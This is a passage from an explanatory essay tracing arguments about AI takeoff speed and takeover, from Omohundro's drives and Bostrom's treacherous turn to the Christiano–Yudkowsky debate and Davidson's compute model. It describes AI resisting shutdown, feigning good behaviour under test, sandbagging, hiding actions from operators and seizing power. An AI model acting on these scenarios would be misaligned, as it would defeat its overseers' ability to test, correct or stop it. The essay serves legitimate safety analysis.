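The more serious obstacles are practical. Nobody has a definition of harm precise enough for a program to check, and a proof about a neural network would have to cover billions of numbers set by training rather than by a person. These obstacles could make verifying a particular superintelligence impossible in practice, even though no theorem rules it out.

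### From chatbots to agents

Meanwhile, companies were building systems that tested Karnofsky's and Gwern's predictions. The first powerful language models were quite close to Karnofsky's tool, since they only took in text and returned text. But in June 2020 OpenAI began giving outside programmers access to its models, and according to a comment under *AGI isn't just a technology*, within a few weeks somebody had connected one to a computer's command line and tried to make it autonomous. Developers then gave models live internet access, start-ups formed to turn them into agents, and OpenAI added plug-ins that let its models browse the web and run code.

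As of December 2026, the leading developers sell their best systems as agents and use them as agents in their own work. The obvious reason is that customers want agents, so building them makes business sense, as *Aren’t AIs just tools?* says on If Anyone Builds It, the website accompanying a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

Karnofsky was right that programmers can separate planning from execution, since the scaffolding around present-day agents is separate from the model. But that separation also makes it very easy to turn a tool into an agent. He was wrong to expect that people would normally keep using advanced AI as a tool, and Gwern, who argued on economic grounds, predicted the outcome much better.

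People still use AI as a tool billions of times a day, for instance when they ask a chatbot about a rash, but this offers little assurance of safety if the same model is running as an agent elsewhere. *Aren't AIs just tools?* also argues that AI changes from a tool into an agent partly inside the model, because training an AI to be more effective makes it more driven. If so, a company that disconnects its agent from the internet would have a system that answers questions but might still have aims of its own.

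### The proposals of 2025 to go back

Two proposals from 2025 aim to make AI a tool again. One comes from Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, and his colleagues. Their paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposes training a system from the start to have no goals in the world. They called it Scientist AI, and Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it.

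Scientist AI has two parts. One generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other answers questions by averaging over those theories:

P(answer | data) = sum over theories of P(theory | data) × P(answer | theory)

For example, suppose patients in a small trial recovered quickly, and the data imply a 70% probability that the drug works and a 30% probability that the infection was clearing up anyway. If the next patient has a 90% chance of recovering under the first theory and 50% under the second, the system calculates a 78% chance of recovery (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78). The calculation doesn't require choosing one theory or pleasing the questioner. The system also treats a press release praising the drug as evidence of what the company said, not as evidence that the drug works. Ordinary language models learn to continue text as people would write it, so they may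 also pick up people's errors, flattery and ambitions.

Bengio and colleagues suggest using Scientist AI for scientific research and as a guardrail on agents. Before an agent acts, Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and software blocks the action if the estimate is above a set limit. The guardrail is probably the most practical part of the proposal, because companies could keep the agents they already make money from.

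The equation is easy to write down, but there are far too many theories to compute it exactly. A neural network would have to approximate it, and training that network might introduce the hidden aims the design is meant to exclude. Forecasts also change what the people who read them do, which is the problem the counterfactual oracle addresses. Anyone who has the system can also turn it into an agent, even though it has no goals, by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and carrying out the answer.

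In his essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre relies on law more than on design. He argues that the danger comes from combining three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. A protein-folding program, for example, is highly intelligent but narrow and passive, while a self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive. Aguirre would allow powerful systems with one or two of the properties and prevent anyone from building systems that are strong in all three. His measures include limits of 10^27 calculations for training a model and 10^20 calculations per second for running one, and strict legal liability for developers of systems that combine all three properties.

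Inspectors can check a limit on computing power by counting chips, whereas autonomy is hard to measure. But as researchers find more efficient methods, the same number of calculations produces a more capable model, so governments would have to keep lowering the limit. It also would not stop someone from adding software that turns a permitted model into an agent. Liability would discourage companies from doing so, though perhaps not a government that wants a military advantage. Some countries would have to accept the limits without being sure that their rivals had.

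Aguirre himself describes that pressure in Keep the Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, where a chief executive competes with firms whose AI advisers make faster and better decisions. The advice keeps proving good, until the executive does little more than click "yes, go ahead". Drexler had thought the pressure to hand over strategic decisions would be weak, because speed matters less for them and people can evaluate the advice. His argument holds only while people can still evaluate it. An executive who approves every recommendation without understanding it does the same job as the software that turns a model into an agent, but more slowly.

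## The theory of a sudden takeover, 2008 to 2014

Vinge asked his readers to picture themselves as the prisoner in the house, and a person in that position would want to get out. A program that plays chess or designs drugs does not dislike confinement, so anyone who expects it to resist its operators has to explain why it would. Between 2008 and 2014, Steve Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky developed an explanation and combined it with Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. The economist Robin Hanson thought they were badly wrong about how far one project could get ahead of the rest of the world.

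### Why a chess robot might resist its off switch

Omohundro, an American computer scientist, gave a talk at a conference in Memphis in March 2008. According to the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he warned that even a chess robot would resist being unplugged, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources unless its designers were very careful.

His reasoning needs only a system that picks whichever action is most likely to achieve its goal. The system doesn't have to feel fear or be programmed to value survival. Suppose a robot's goal is to win as many games as possible. It expects to win 1,000 over the next year if it stays on, but an engineer is about to switch it off. If the robot does nothing, it wins no more games. If it has a one-in-five chance of stopping the engineer, trying gains it 200 wins on average, so it tries.

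By the same arithmetic, the robot would have reason to get more computers, which would improve its play, and to prevent anyone from changing its goal to draughts, since a draughts robot wins no chess games. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), the paper behind the talk, calls these "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence, in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012). His list of intermediate goals that serve almost any final goal also includes greater intelligence and better technology. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and people can have good reason to do something, such as file a tax return, without feeling an urge to do it.

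Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that a chess program could not even consider resisting being switched off, because a program's goal has meaning only within the search space its programmers defined. No legal chess move disables an off switch, so more computing power just produces better chess. This is right about ordinary chess programs, but the objection is much weaker for the drug agent, which can send emails and rent computers, because somebody has already put the outside world into its search space.

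Omohundro later reduced the argument to one sentence about chess and being turned off. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016), he complained that very smart people kept rejecting something his nine-year-old nephew could follow. But the argument assumes that "play good chess" means playing over an open-ended future. If it means finding the best move in the present position, still running tomorrow does not help the program achieve its goal.

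Omohundro also had to explain why advanced systems would pursue goals so consistently. He described a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who therefore wastes time and energy going round in circles. He argued that a system that can examine and modify itself would have reason to remove such inconsistencies, and would end up behaving like the rational agent of economics textbooks. Bostrom was less sure, because an agent that doesn't expect anyone to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them, and removing them takes effort.

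*AI prediction case study 5* splits Omohundro's thesis into a weak claim, that a generic AI design could end up with the drives he describes, and a strong claim, that it very likely would. It finds strong evidence for the weak claim. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares called the existing arguments for instrumental convergence intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical", and tried to formalize them mathematically.

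Bostrom himself listed exceptions. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence, and one surrounded by equally powerful rivals may not find it worthwhile to grab resources. An agent's reason to do something can also be weaker than its reason not to. If the chess robot lost 500 points for disobeying the engineer, resisting would be worth 200 − 500 = −300 points, so it would let him switch it off. But it is difficult to make sure that a system that learns its goals from training has such a penalty among them.

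Giving an AI a modest goal may not limit its behavior as much as it seems to. Bostrom considered an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use extra resources to keep checking the count, because each check slightly raises the probability that it has succeeded. It has no reason to stop unless checking has a drawback or the agent has something better to do.

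### Intelligence without good goals

In the same paper, Bostrom set out the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal. This was his answer to the natural objection that a superintelligence would be too wise to wreck the world for the sake of chess. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A system could excel at all of these and use them to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

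The thesis gets some support from the philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. On that view, a system could learn every fact about human suffering and still do nothing about it. Bostrom did not want to rely on Hume, so he also used the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. He may well be irrational, but he could still be very good at planning. Similarly, even if there are moral truths that every fully rational being would obey, a machine could be an excellent planner without being fully rational in that sense.

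There are a few limits on which goals can go with which levels of intelligence. A very simple system may not have room for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

This seems to me a strong argument that intelligence does not guarantee good goals.

The orthogonality thesis doesn't give a probability that a superintelligence would have bad goals. Bostrom noted that it concerns what is logically possible, and that giving a superintelligence a particular goal might be hard in practice. He thought a machine that values only the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one with human values. His view was plausible when people expected programmers to write goals by hand, but it tells us little about systems that learn from human text and feedback. *The Problem* (2024), by Yudkowsky's organisation, now called the Machine Intelligence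 Research Institute (MIRI), argues separately that superintelligent systems will very likely pursue goals and that these will very likely be the wrong ones.

### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

Neither thesis implies that anything will happen quickly. Bostrom took up speed in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he wrote:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that the developers, the rest of the world and the system itself put into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further improvement takes. Neither has an agreed unit, so Bostrom described the equation as qualitative.

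In an example with invented units, developers supply 100 units of effort every month, and the system adds effort equal to its own capability, which starts at 10. Recalcitrance stays at 10, so each unit of capability takes ten units of effort. In the first month, the system therefore gains (100 + 10) ÷ 10 = 11 units of capability.

| Month | Capability | System's share of the effort | Gain over the next month |
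|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9% | 11 |
| 6 | 95 | 49% | 19 |
| 12 | 245 | 71% | 35 |
| 24 | 983 | 91% | 108 |
| 48 | 10,572 | 99% | 1,067 |

After seven months, the system contributes more than its developers do (about 114 units a month against 100), a point Bostrom called the crossover. Growth then approaches a steady exponential, doubling about every seven months. If the system contributed nothing, it would gain 10 a month and reach only 490 after four years.

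These figures depend heavily on recalcitrance staying the same. If it rises in proportion to the total effort, the system gains 11 a month forever and reaches 538 after four years, barely more than it would reach without self-improvement. If recalcitrance falls as the system improves, growth can be faster than exponential.

Bostrom sorted takeoffs by how long they last, as *Superintelligence 6*, the notes for an online reading group on his book, summarises:

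- A fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days. People can do little beyond what they have already prepared.
- A moderate takeoff takes months or years. Governments can use the institutions and security systems they have, but probably can't build new ones in time.
- A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, long enough to train experts, negotiate treaties and try several approaches.

Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one. A system with roughly human ability might run on thousands more computers as soon as somebody paid for them, and it might read a whole library in a few weeks. Developers might also be missing a single insight that would take their system from well below human level to well above it. He borrowed another argument from Yudkowsky, who thought people exaggerate the difference in intelligence between a dull person and Einstein because they rarely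 compare either with a mouse. An AI might therefore take a long time to reach the dull person's level and then pass Einstein's within a month.

Katja Grace, the researcher who ran the reading group, found the case weak. She asked why a machine that could read so fast would not have read most of the internet already, on its way to human level. Likewise, if cheap computers helped, developers would presumably have bought them earlier. The way large language models are built has since supported her point about reading, because developers train them on enormous amounts of text from the start.

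Grace also doubted that one project would reach the crossover soon. In *Superintelligence 6*, she imagined Google making its search 10% faster. If its employees spend 0.5% of their working time searching, they save 0.05% of their working time, and Google makes its next improvement about 0.05% faster. This feedback loop is very weak. For the loop to matter, a project has to produce most of what it uses. An AI that could do all the work of AI researchers would come much closer to this than a search engine, though it would still need chips and electricity from other companies.

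More effort may not produce proportionally more progress either. Funding for renewable energy rose steeply around 1980, after the oil crisis, yet Grace found surprisingly little relationship between funding and several measures of technical progress. The writer Kevin Kelly made a related objection, that slower processes, such as the animal tests a new drug needs, would soon limit the benefit of faster thinking.

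### The treacherous turn

If a takeoff might leave no time to react, operators need to know beforehand whether the system is safe. In a passage quoted in *Treacherous turns in the wild* (Muehlhauser 2021), Bostrom saw a flaw in testing the system in a sandbox and releasing it only if it behaves well. Good behaviour gets a system released whether or not it is aligned, so a misaligned system intelligent enough to work this out would cooperate until it was too strong to stop. Bostrom called this a treacherous turn.

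Tests help show whether a system is aligned only if aligned and misaligned systems would behave differently in them. Suppose operators initially think there is a 50% chance that their system is misaligned. An aligned system would pass every test. If a misaligned system would be careless and have a 50% chance of failing each test, ten passes in a row would lower the chance of misalignment to about 0.1%. But if a misaligned system would recognise every test and behave well in it, the chance would stay at 50% however many tests the system passed.

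A long safety record can also mislead. Bostrom imagined driverless cars and military robots causing fewer accidents over the years as they got smarter. People would conclude from good data that smarter AI is safer, but all the data would come from systems too weak to gain anything by pretending to be safe.

A system might also hide its abilities. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) discusses "sandbagging", in which a system deliberately does badly on a test of what it can do. The paper also compares behaving well only under test to the Volkswagen diesel cars that switched to a low-emission mode when they detected an emissions test. The cars needed no desires or understanding to do this, although people had written their software to cheat.

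Some treacherous turns would involve no long-term deception. In one of Bostrom's examples, developers give an AI the goal of making its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being useful and pleasant, and it gets better at both. Then it becomes capable enough to do it by putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain. Its goal has not changed, but it now has an option it lacked in testing.

Bostrom's argument requires only that good behaviour is weak evidence of safety in a system capable of faking it. If good behaviour were instead treated as a sign of deception, no test could ever count in a system's favour. Such a system would also probably not become a perfect liar overnight. Children lie badly before they lie well, and an AI's first clumsy attempts could warn its operators. They might have years to catch one during a slow takeoff but only an afternoon during a fast one, so much of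 the force of the treacherous turn depends on the speed of takeoff.

### From a head start to domination

A system that waits until it can win also needs a way to gain enough power. Bostrom argued that a fast takeoff could provide a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others. He looked at six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed, including nuclear weapons and satellites, and the runner-up was between one and 60 months behind. If a takeoff lasts a few days, the leader will finish before a rival even one month behind has started. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time.

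Bostrom thought a moderate takeoff could also be enough. Suppose a project needs nine months to go from human level to the crossover and three more to reach superintelligence, and its nearest rival is six months behind. The leader has a superintelligence after 12 months, and the rival reaches the crossover after 15. In the three months between, the leader could try to disable the rival's project.

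*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of experts who still make this argument. They expect that once AI does most AI research, any gap between the leader and the others can only grow. The worked example above suggests that self-improvement alone would not lengthen the leader's head start. If two identical projects start six months apart, the leader's system is more than nine times as capable when the second project starts (95 against 10), but only 1.8 times as capable by month 48 (10,572 against 5,924). The absolute gap has grown from 85 to 4,648, but the leader is still exactly six months ahead. To get further ahead in time, it would need some other advantage, such as falling recalcitrance or the ability to sabotage its rivals.

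Even a huge lead in productivity might not let a small project dominate the world. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that a team with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries if it became 1,000 times as productive. He thought governments were more likely to seize such a project's assets than to let it take theirs.

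Others replied that the project would not have to outproduce everyone. It could steal, or concentrate on a small but crucial part of the economy, such as all the armies of the northern hemisphere. They cited Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro, who conquered empires of millions with a few hundred Spaniards each. Epidemics and large numbers of local allies also helped the Spaniards. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became an AI forecaster, answered that an AI could find allies too, for instance by advising one side in a war between humans. That seems a fair answer, but it makes the takeover depend on politics as well as technology, and perhaps on a lot of luck.

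Amadori and colleagues describe two groups of experts. One expects the first company or country with superintelligence to dominate the world, and the other expects the superintelligence itself to do so. Both expect superintelligence to bring an overwhelming lead, but they disagree about whether its operators would control the system.

### Hanson against Yudkowsky

Hanson had disputed the idea of one project outgrowing the world well before Bostrom's book. In late 2008 he and Yudkowsky argued about it at length on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for, and later debated it in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. People call this the Foom debate, after a nickname for a very fast takeoff. *AI Takeoff* describes foom as a fast, abrupt and local increase in capability. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most about whether the increase would be local.

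In 2008 Hanson suggested that the world economy, which doubled about every 15 years, might one day double every few weeks once machines could replace human workers. But he expected the growth to be spread across many companies and countries, since farming and industry had both transformed the world without any single farm or factory taking it over.

A favourite example of his was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In the 1960s Engelbart planned to use computers to build better tools, then use those tools to build still better ones. This was recursive improvement, and some of the tools were remarkable, but his laboratory did not outgrow the rest of the economy. It made only a small part of what it used, and other people adopted its ideas.

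Hanson also thought that intelligence depends mostly on many small pieces of knowledge and technique, with few big secrets for one team to discover. Suppose the world finds 1,000 improvements in a year, each adding 0.1% to a system's capability, and the best project finds 50 of them. With only its own discoveries, the project would make its system about 5% more capable, but with everyone's it would make the system 2.7 times as capable. The project therefore does much better by trading discoveries than by keeping its own secret, and its discoveries also leak as employees change jobs and rivals copy its products.

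Yudkowsky replied that economic history was a poor guide because human brains had stayed much the same throughout it. He argued that an AI able to improve its own design would also become better at making further improvements, whereas Engelbart's tools could not redesign Engelbart's brain. He also doubted that the AI's discoveries would spread so easily, because a project could keep them secret and a change to one AI's design might not work in an AI built differently.

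Yudkowsky's main historical example was human evolution. Human brains are three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and broadly similar in design, but chimpanzees have developed neither agriculture nor spaceflight. He took this to suggest that a fairly small change in a mind could bring enormous power, and that those left behind could not simply copy it. Hanson thought humans had pulled ahead because language and culture let them share what they learned, so he took their success as evidence for the power of sharing.

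In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky identified the main unknown as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much additional thinking a system gets by using its thinking to improve itself. He had earlier compared this to a nuclear chain reaction. If every 100 improvements lead to 90 more, those 90 lead to 81, and the process stops after about 1,000 improvements in total. If every 100 lead to 110, the process keeps growing until something outside stops it.

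He looked for evidence in the growth of human ancestors' brains, in Moore's law and in the history of computer chess, but none of it settled the matter. Chess programs gained rating points fairly steadily while their computing power grew exponentially. That could mean returns on computing power diminish steeply, or that rating points are a poor measure of how much better a mind has become. He proposed that each side write down its assumed growth curve and say which historical observations would rule it out.

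Hanson and Yudkowsky never agreed on how much intelligence depends on accumulated knowledge rather than the design of the mind, or on how quickly a leading AI project's discoveries would reach its rivals. They also could not directly measure how much an AI would gain by using its intelligence to improve itself, because in 2013 no AI system did a significant share of AI research.

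## The reply that progress would be continuous, 2018 to 2023

Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued mainly about whether one project could outgrow the rest of the world. Ten years later, Paul Christiano revisited some of Hanson's arguments and added new ones, as *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts. Christiano had already doubted that one project could overpower the world's militaries.

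In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano wrote that the real disagreement was about what happens before anyone builds a very powerful AI. He expected weaker systems to have changed the world radically by then. As he understood his opponents, they expected a world much like that of 2018, except that someone was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. If Christiano was right, an escaping system would face rivals nearly as capable, and people who had already seen weaker systems go wrong.

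### What Christiano meant by slow

Christiano called a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles in any single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, whereas the world economy normally grows by about 3%.

The historical record mostly fits this pattern. *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long world output took to double each time, starting from the year 0: 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15, after which growth slowed. No doubling in the list took less than a third as long as the one before. The research project AI Impacts looked for cases where output doubled over some period without first having doubled over a period four times as long. The most recent case it found was before 3000 BC. A fast takeoff would therefore be the first such case in about 5,000 years, although estimates of ancient output are very rough.

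Christiano argued that a worse version of something is easier to build than a better one, and that a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would have almost as big an impact. If a company can raise $10 billion to train a system capable of taking over the world, somebody could probably have raised $5 billion six months earlier for a system that merely transformed the world, and collected the profits in the meantime. Christiano also argued that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it. He considered nuclear weapons the biggest exception to this pattern in the history of technology.

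This "slow" path could still take only a few years. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* considers AI that can substitute perfectly for human workers and whose output triples every year. In the table, human output stays at 100.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the past year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101 | – |
| 1 | 3.7 | 104 | 2% |
| 2 | 11 | 111 | 7% |
| 3 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
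| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles in the first four years, and a little ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling. It then doubles again in the fifth year alone. This counts as a slow takeoff, yet AI goes from about 1% of the economy to half of it in four years. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* similarly argues that Christiano's continuous takeoff is much faster than any mainstream view predicts.

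### How often technologies jump

Christiano's argument relies on technologies rarely improving in sudden leaps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated until 2020) checked this against history. The researchers measured each leap by how many years ahead of the previous trend it arrived. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new machine reaches 800, that is 100 years of progress in five, so the machine is 95 years early.

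The researchers called a jump large if it amounted to at least 100 years of progress, and robust if it was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend. They examined 38 trends and found large, robust jumps in 12 of them, caused by ten events. One was the atomic bomb. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half to twice the power of TNT, weight for weight, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

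Grace (2020) found in *Discontinuous progress in history* that a trend had, on average, about a 0.1% chance of a large, robust jump in any year, or about 1% per decade. Such jumps nonetheless accounted for 14% of all the progress in the average trend, and Grace concluded that they were more common than she had thought, though still not that common. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews the arguments for treating artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all cognitive work as well as people) as an exception. AI Impacts was not convinced by any of them but considered the question open.

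These figures are weak evidence about AI. The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they call the rate a loose upper bound for similar technologies. The rate is also for a single trend, and AI has many abilities that could matter. If 20 of them each had an independent 0.1% chance of jumping every year, the chance of at least one jump in a decade would be about 18%.

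A jump on a graph also doesn't necessarily change much in the world. The first transatlantic telegraph cable was thousands of years ahead of the trend in the speed of short messages, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words, and a ship was faster for messages over about 1,400 words. Even penicillin caused no jump in the figures for syphilis deaths.

One pattern in the data supports Christiano. Trends in product features, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting smaller and less certain ones, while the other trends averaged 0.7. Many of these features were not what people mainly wanted. The Paris Gun of the First World War fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile, but it was inaccurate and its shells were small. Companies care a lot about how useful their AI is, so usefulness may improve more smoothly than shell altitude did.

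Air travel, by contrast, caused a sudden jump in the speed record for crossing the Atlantic. In 1903 the Wright brothers' plane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as the record-holding ocean liners of 1909, but only for hundreds of feet. Planes gained speed and range over the next 16 years without affecting the record, because none could fly the whole way. In 1919 one finally had enough range, and it crossed about four times as fast as the fastest liner.

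### Yudkowsky's case for thresholds

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the 2018 essay in a text chat. Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly worse system would come before a very powerful one, perhaps only hours before. He denied that the slightly worse system would have nearly as much impact, and again pointed to chimpanzees. He estimated that they have at least 95% of the brain technology that humans have, but less than 10% of the impact on the world.

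Christiano had already answered this comparison in his essay. He argued that evolution did not select chimpanzees for their ability to do science or build machines, whereas AI developers deliberately make their systems useful. An AI at the chimpanzee's stage of development would therefore look nothing like a chimpanzee, and might already be enormously powerful.

Yudkowsky replied that evolution had not selected humans for building nuclear plants either. It selected them for things like chipping handaxes and outwitting each other, and the resulting brain could also master physics, chemistry and metallurgy. Since evolution adds only a few genes at a time, he inferred that a small change to a mind can add many abilities at once. The human brain shows that such designs exist, but it is much weaker evidence that AI developers will find one suddenly, because they use different materials and a different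 method.

He also returned to his comparison with a nuclear chain reaction, this time to stress how narrow the threshold is. If each neutron produces an average of 0.999 new ones, a thousand neutrons dwindle to practically none after 10,000 generations, while at an average of 1.001 they grow to about 22 million.

The arithmetic is right, but crossing a threshold is not enough to produce a sudden takeover. If each generation of neutrons is 1.001 times the size of the last, their number takes about 700 generations to double. This happens quickly in a reactor because a generation lasts a fraction of a second. If each AI system took a month to produce a successor that was better by the same factor, capability would take about 58 years to double. Self-improvement would be explosive only if the generations were short or the gain in each rose well above the threshold.

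Yudkowsky gives another example, more relevant to control, in which an AI gradually gets better at hiding its actions from its operators. While it can hide only 95% of what they would object to, it has good reason not to act, because they would catch it. Once it can hide everything, it has reason to act. Its behaviour then changes all at once even though its ability to hide improved smoothly, so a treacherous turn could happen during a perfectly continuous takeoff.

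He also did not expect the economy to provide a warning. He said that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, and that most of the remaining time went on getting permission to use it. Weaker AI systems would face the same obstacles, so world output might stay on trend until a system became powerful enough to bypass them.

Christiano thought any AI that could improve itself explosively would have had predecessors that did nearly the same thing more slowly. If one AI could do it in a day, another could have done it in a month several years earlier, and that one would have started the explosion. He expected AI first to double the speed of AI research, then perhaps to double it again after six months, and again after three more.

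They also disagreed about surprise inventions. Yudkowsky thought important advances often come from odd prototypes at the edge of a big field, as the Wright brothers' plane did. Christiano expected companies to be spending trillions on AI by the time it became dangerous. Later in the exchange, he argued that small ideas rarely have big impacts in fields where many people are already looking.

Christiano asked Yudkowsky for predictions they could bet on, and offered several of his own. For example, he expected coding assistants to improve step by step, with revenue from OpenAI's Codex starting below $10 million a year and then doubling annually. Yudkowsky said he would not be very surprised if the technology either stagnated for five years or took a massive leap in two. He may have been describing his uncertainty honestly, but an answer this broad means that little of what happens before a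 takeover could count against his view.

### Davidson's model

Two years later Tom Davidson, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published the first detailed quantitative model of a continuous takeoff. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%, with each task weighted by its economic value. The research group Epoch AI wrote the code and published a version in which readers can change the assumptions, which it describes in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

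The model treats progress as growth in "effective compute", which combines the number of calculations used to train an AI with the quality of the training methods:

effective compute = software quality × calculations per dollar × dollars spent

If a better method achieves the same result with half the calculations, software quality doubles. Doubling all three terms would make effective compute eight times as large.

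Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do every cognitive task would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. In a simple calculation, human investment alone increases effective compute tenfold every two years, so crossing that gap takes eight years. When he modelled investment in more detail and included bottlenecks, the crossing took about 12 years. When he also included AI systems doing more and more of the research, it took about five.

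He then ran the model many times with different plausible inputs. The median was 2.9 years, with a 10% chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10% chance of more than 12.5. This period ends at roughly human-level AI, where takeoff in Bostrom's sense begins. Davidson guessed that superintelligence would follow in less than another year, mainly because a huge supply of AI researchers would be improving the software. Even this continuous path would then be a "moderate" takeoff in Bostrom's terms, which Bostrom thought might still let one project dominate.

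In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson wrote that "probably the biggest determinant" of takeoff speed was the gap in difficulty between automating a fifth of tasks and automating all of them. He thought anything from a factor of ten to a factor of 100 million was plausible. In the simple calculation, the smaller gap would take two years to cross and the larger 16.

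There is little direct evidence about the size of the gap. AI does especially well at tasks that reward memory, have plenty of data or have answers that are easy to check, so it might automate 20% of work long before it can do the rest. Comparisons between human and chimpanzee brains suggest a smaller gap, but Davidson noted that they treat intelligence as a single scale.

The model also leaves out delays in deploying AI, and it does not treat training data as a separate input that could run short. It shows how short a continuous takeoff could be, but because it assumes that capabilities improve continuously, it cannot settle whether Christiano or Yudkowsky was right about that.

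### Continuous does not mean slow

Progress is continuous if each system is only slightly better than the one before, but it can still be fast if new systems arrive in quick succession. In *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander compared this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down safely. Even assuming no jumps, Tom Davidson gave about a 15% chance that AI would go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to 100% in less than a year, and about a 60% chance that it would do so in less than five.

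Institutions could easily respond too slowly to progress this fast. Suppose, in the earlier table, that legislators become alarmed in year 2, when AI produces 11% as much as people do. If they need three years to pass a law and put it into effect, AI will be producing three times as much as people by then. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, warns that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s. It recommends that governments agree in advance on what would make them reconsider their plans, such as AI carrying out more than half of AI research.

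Slow adoption might not give people more time. Davidson expected companies to take about ten years to put aligned AI to work in nearly all economic tasks, even if its abilities took only three years to develop. But that delay comes from regulation, caution and slow decisions, which a misaligned system strong enough to disempower people could bypass. Its effect on the world could then rise very suddenly, even though its abilities had developed more gradually.

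Earlier, weaker systems would give people warnings, but somebody would have to understand the warnings and act on them. Christiano expected everyone to be "already freaking out" by the time very powerful AI arrived. Yudkowsky pointed to Covid-19, when rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories after securing their own supplies. Operators might also mistake a warning for good behaviour, as in a treacherous turn. Even if one company stopped, another could carry on.

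Developments since 2023 have supported parts of both views. Christiano considered Codex "still not useful" in 2021 and expected gradual improvement until such systems greatly sped up coding. Coding agents have broadly followed that path, and AI is now one of the most heavily funded technologies in the world, which makes an overlooked prototype less likely. But AI has become this capable while world output has grown at close to its usual rate, as Yudkowsky expected. A four-year doubling of output could still come first, though Davidson gave a 15% chance that AI would become able to disempower humanity while adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy.

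Davidson also thought in 2023 that AGI was unlikely by 2030. Sarma and colleagues found that surveys, prediction markets and computing-based models had all since moved towards earlier dates. In Davidson's model, the easier AGI is to build, the shorter the takeoff, because the gap between AI that can do a fifth of the work and AI that can do all of it is smaller.

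## Accounts of how power would pass to AI systems, 2019 to 2026

A fast takeoff could produce an extremely intelligent system within months, but people would still own the computers it ran on, as well as the factories, laboratories and weapons. Since 2019, several writers have tried to explain how such a system could gain power over people. Some describe a takeover, and others describe people giving power away until they cannot take it back.

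### Outnumbering people

In his 2014 book, Bostrom imagined an AI with superhuman skill at hacking, persuasion and developing weapons. Karnofsky had once expected advanced AI to remain a tool, but in 2022 he argued that even AI with roughly human ability might be able to defeat humanity (*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes).

His argument starts from the fact that training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. He assumed that the first AI able to do everything a remote worker can do would take 10^30 calculations to train, and that one copy would need 10^14 calculations per second to run:

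10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds ≈ 300 million years

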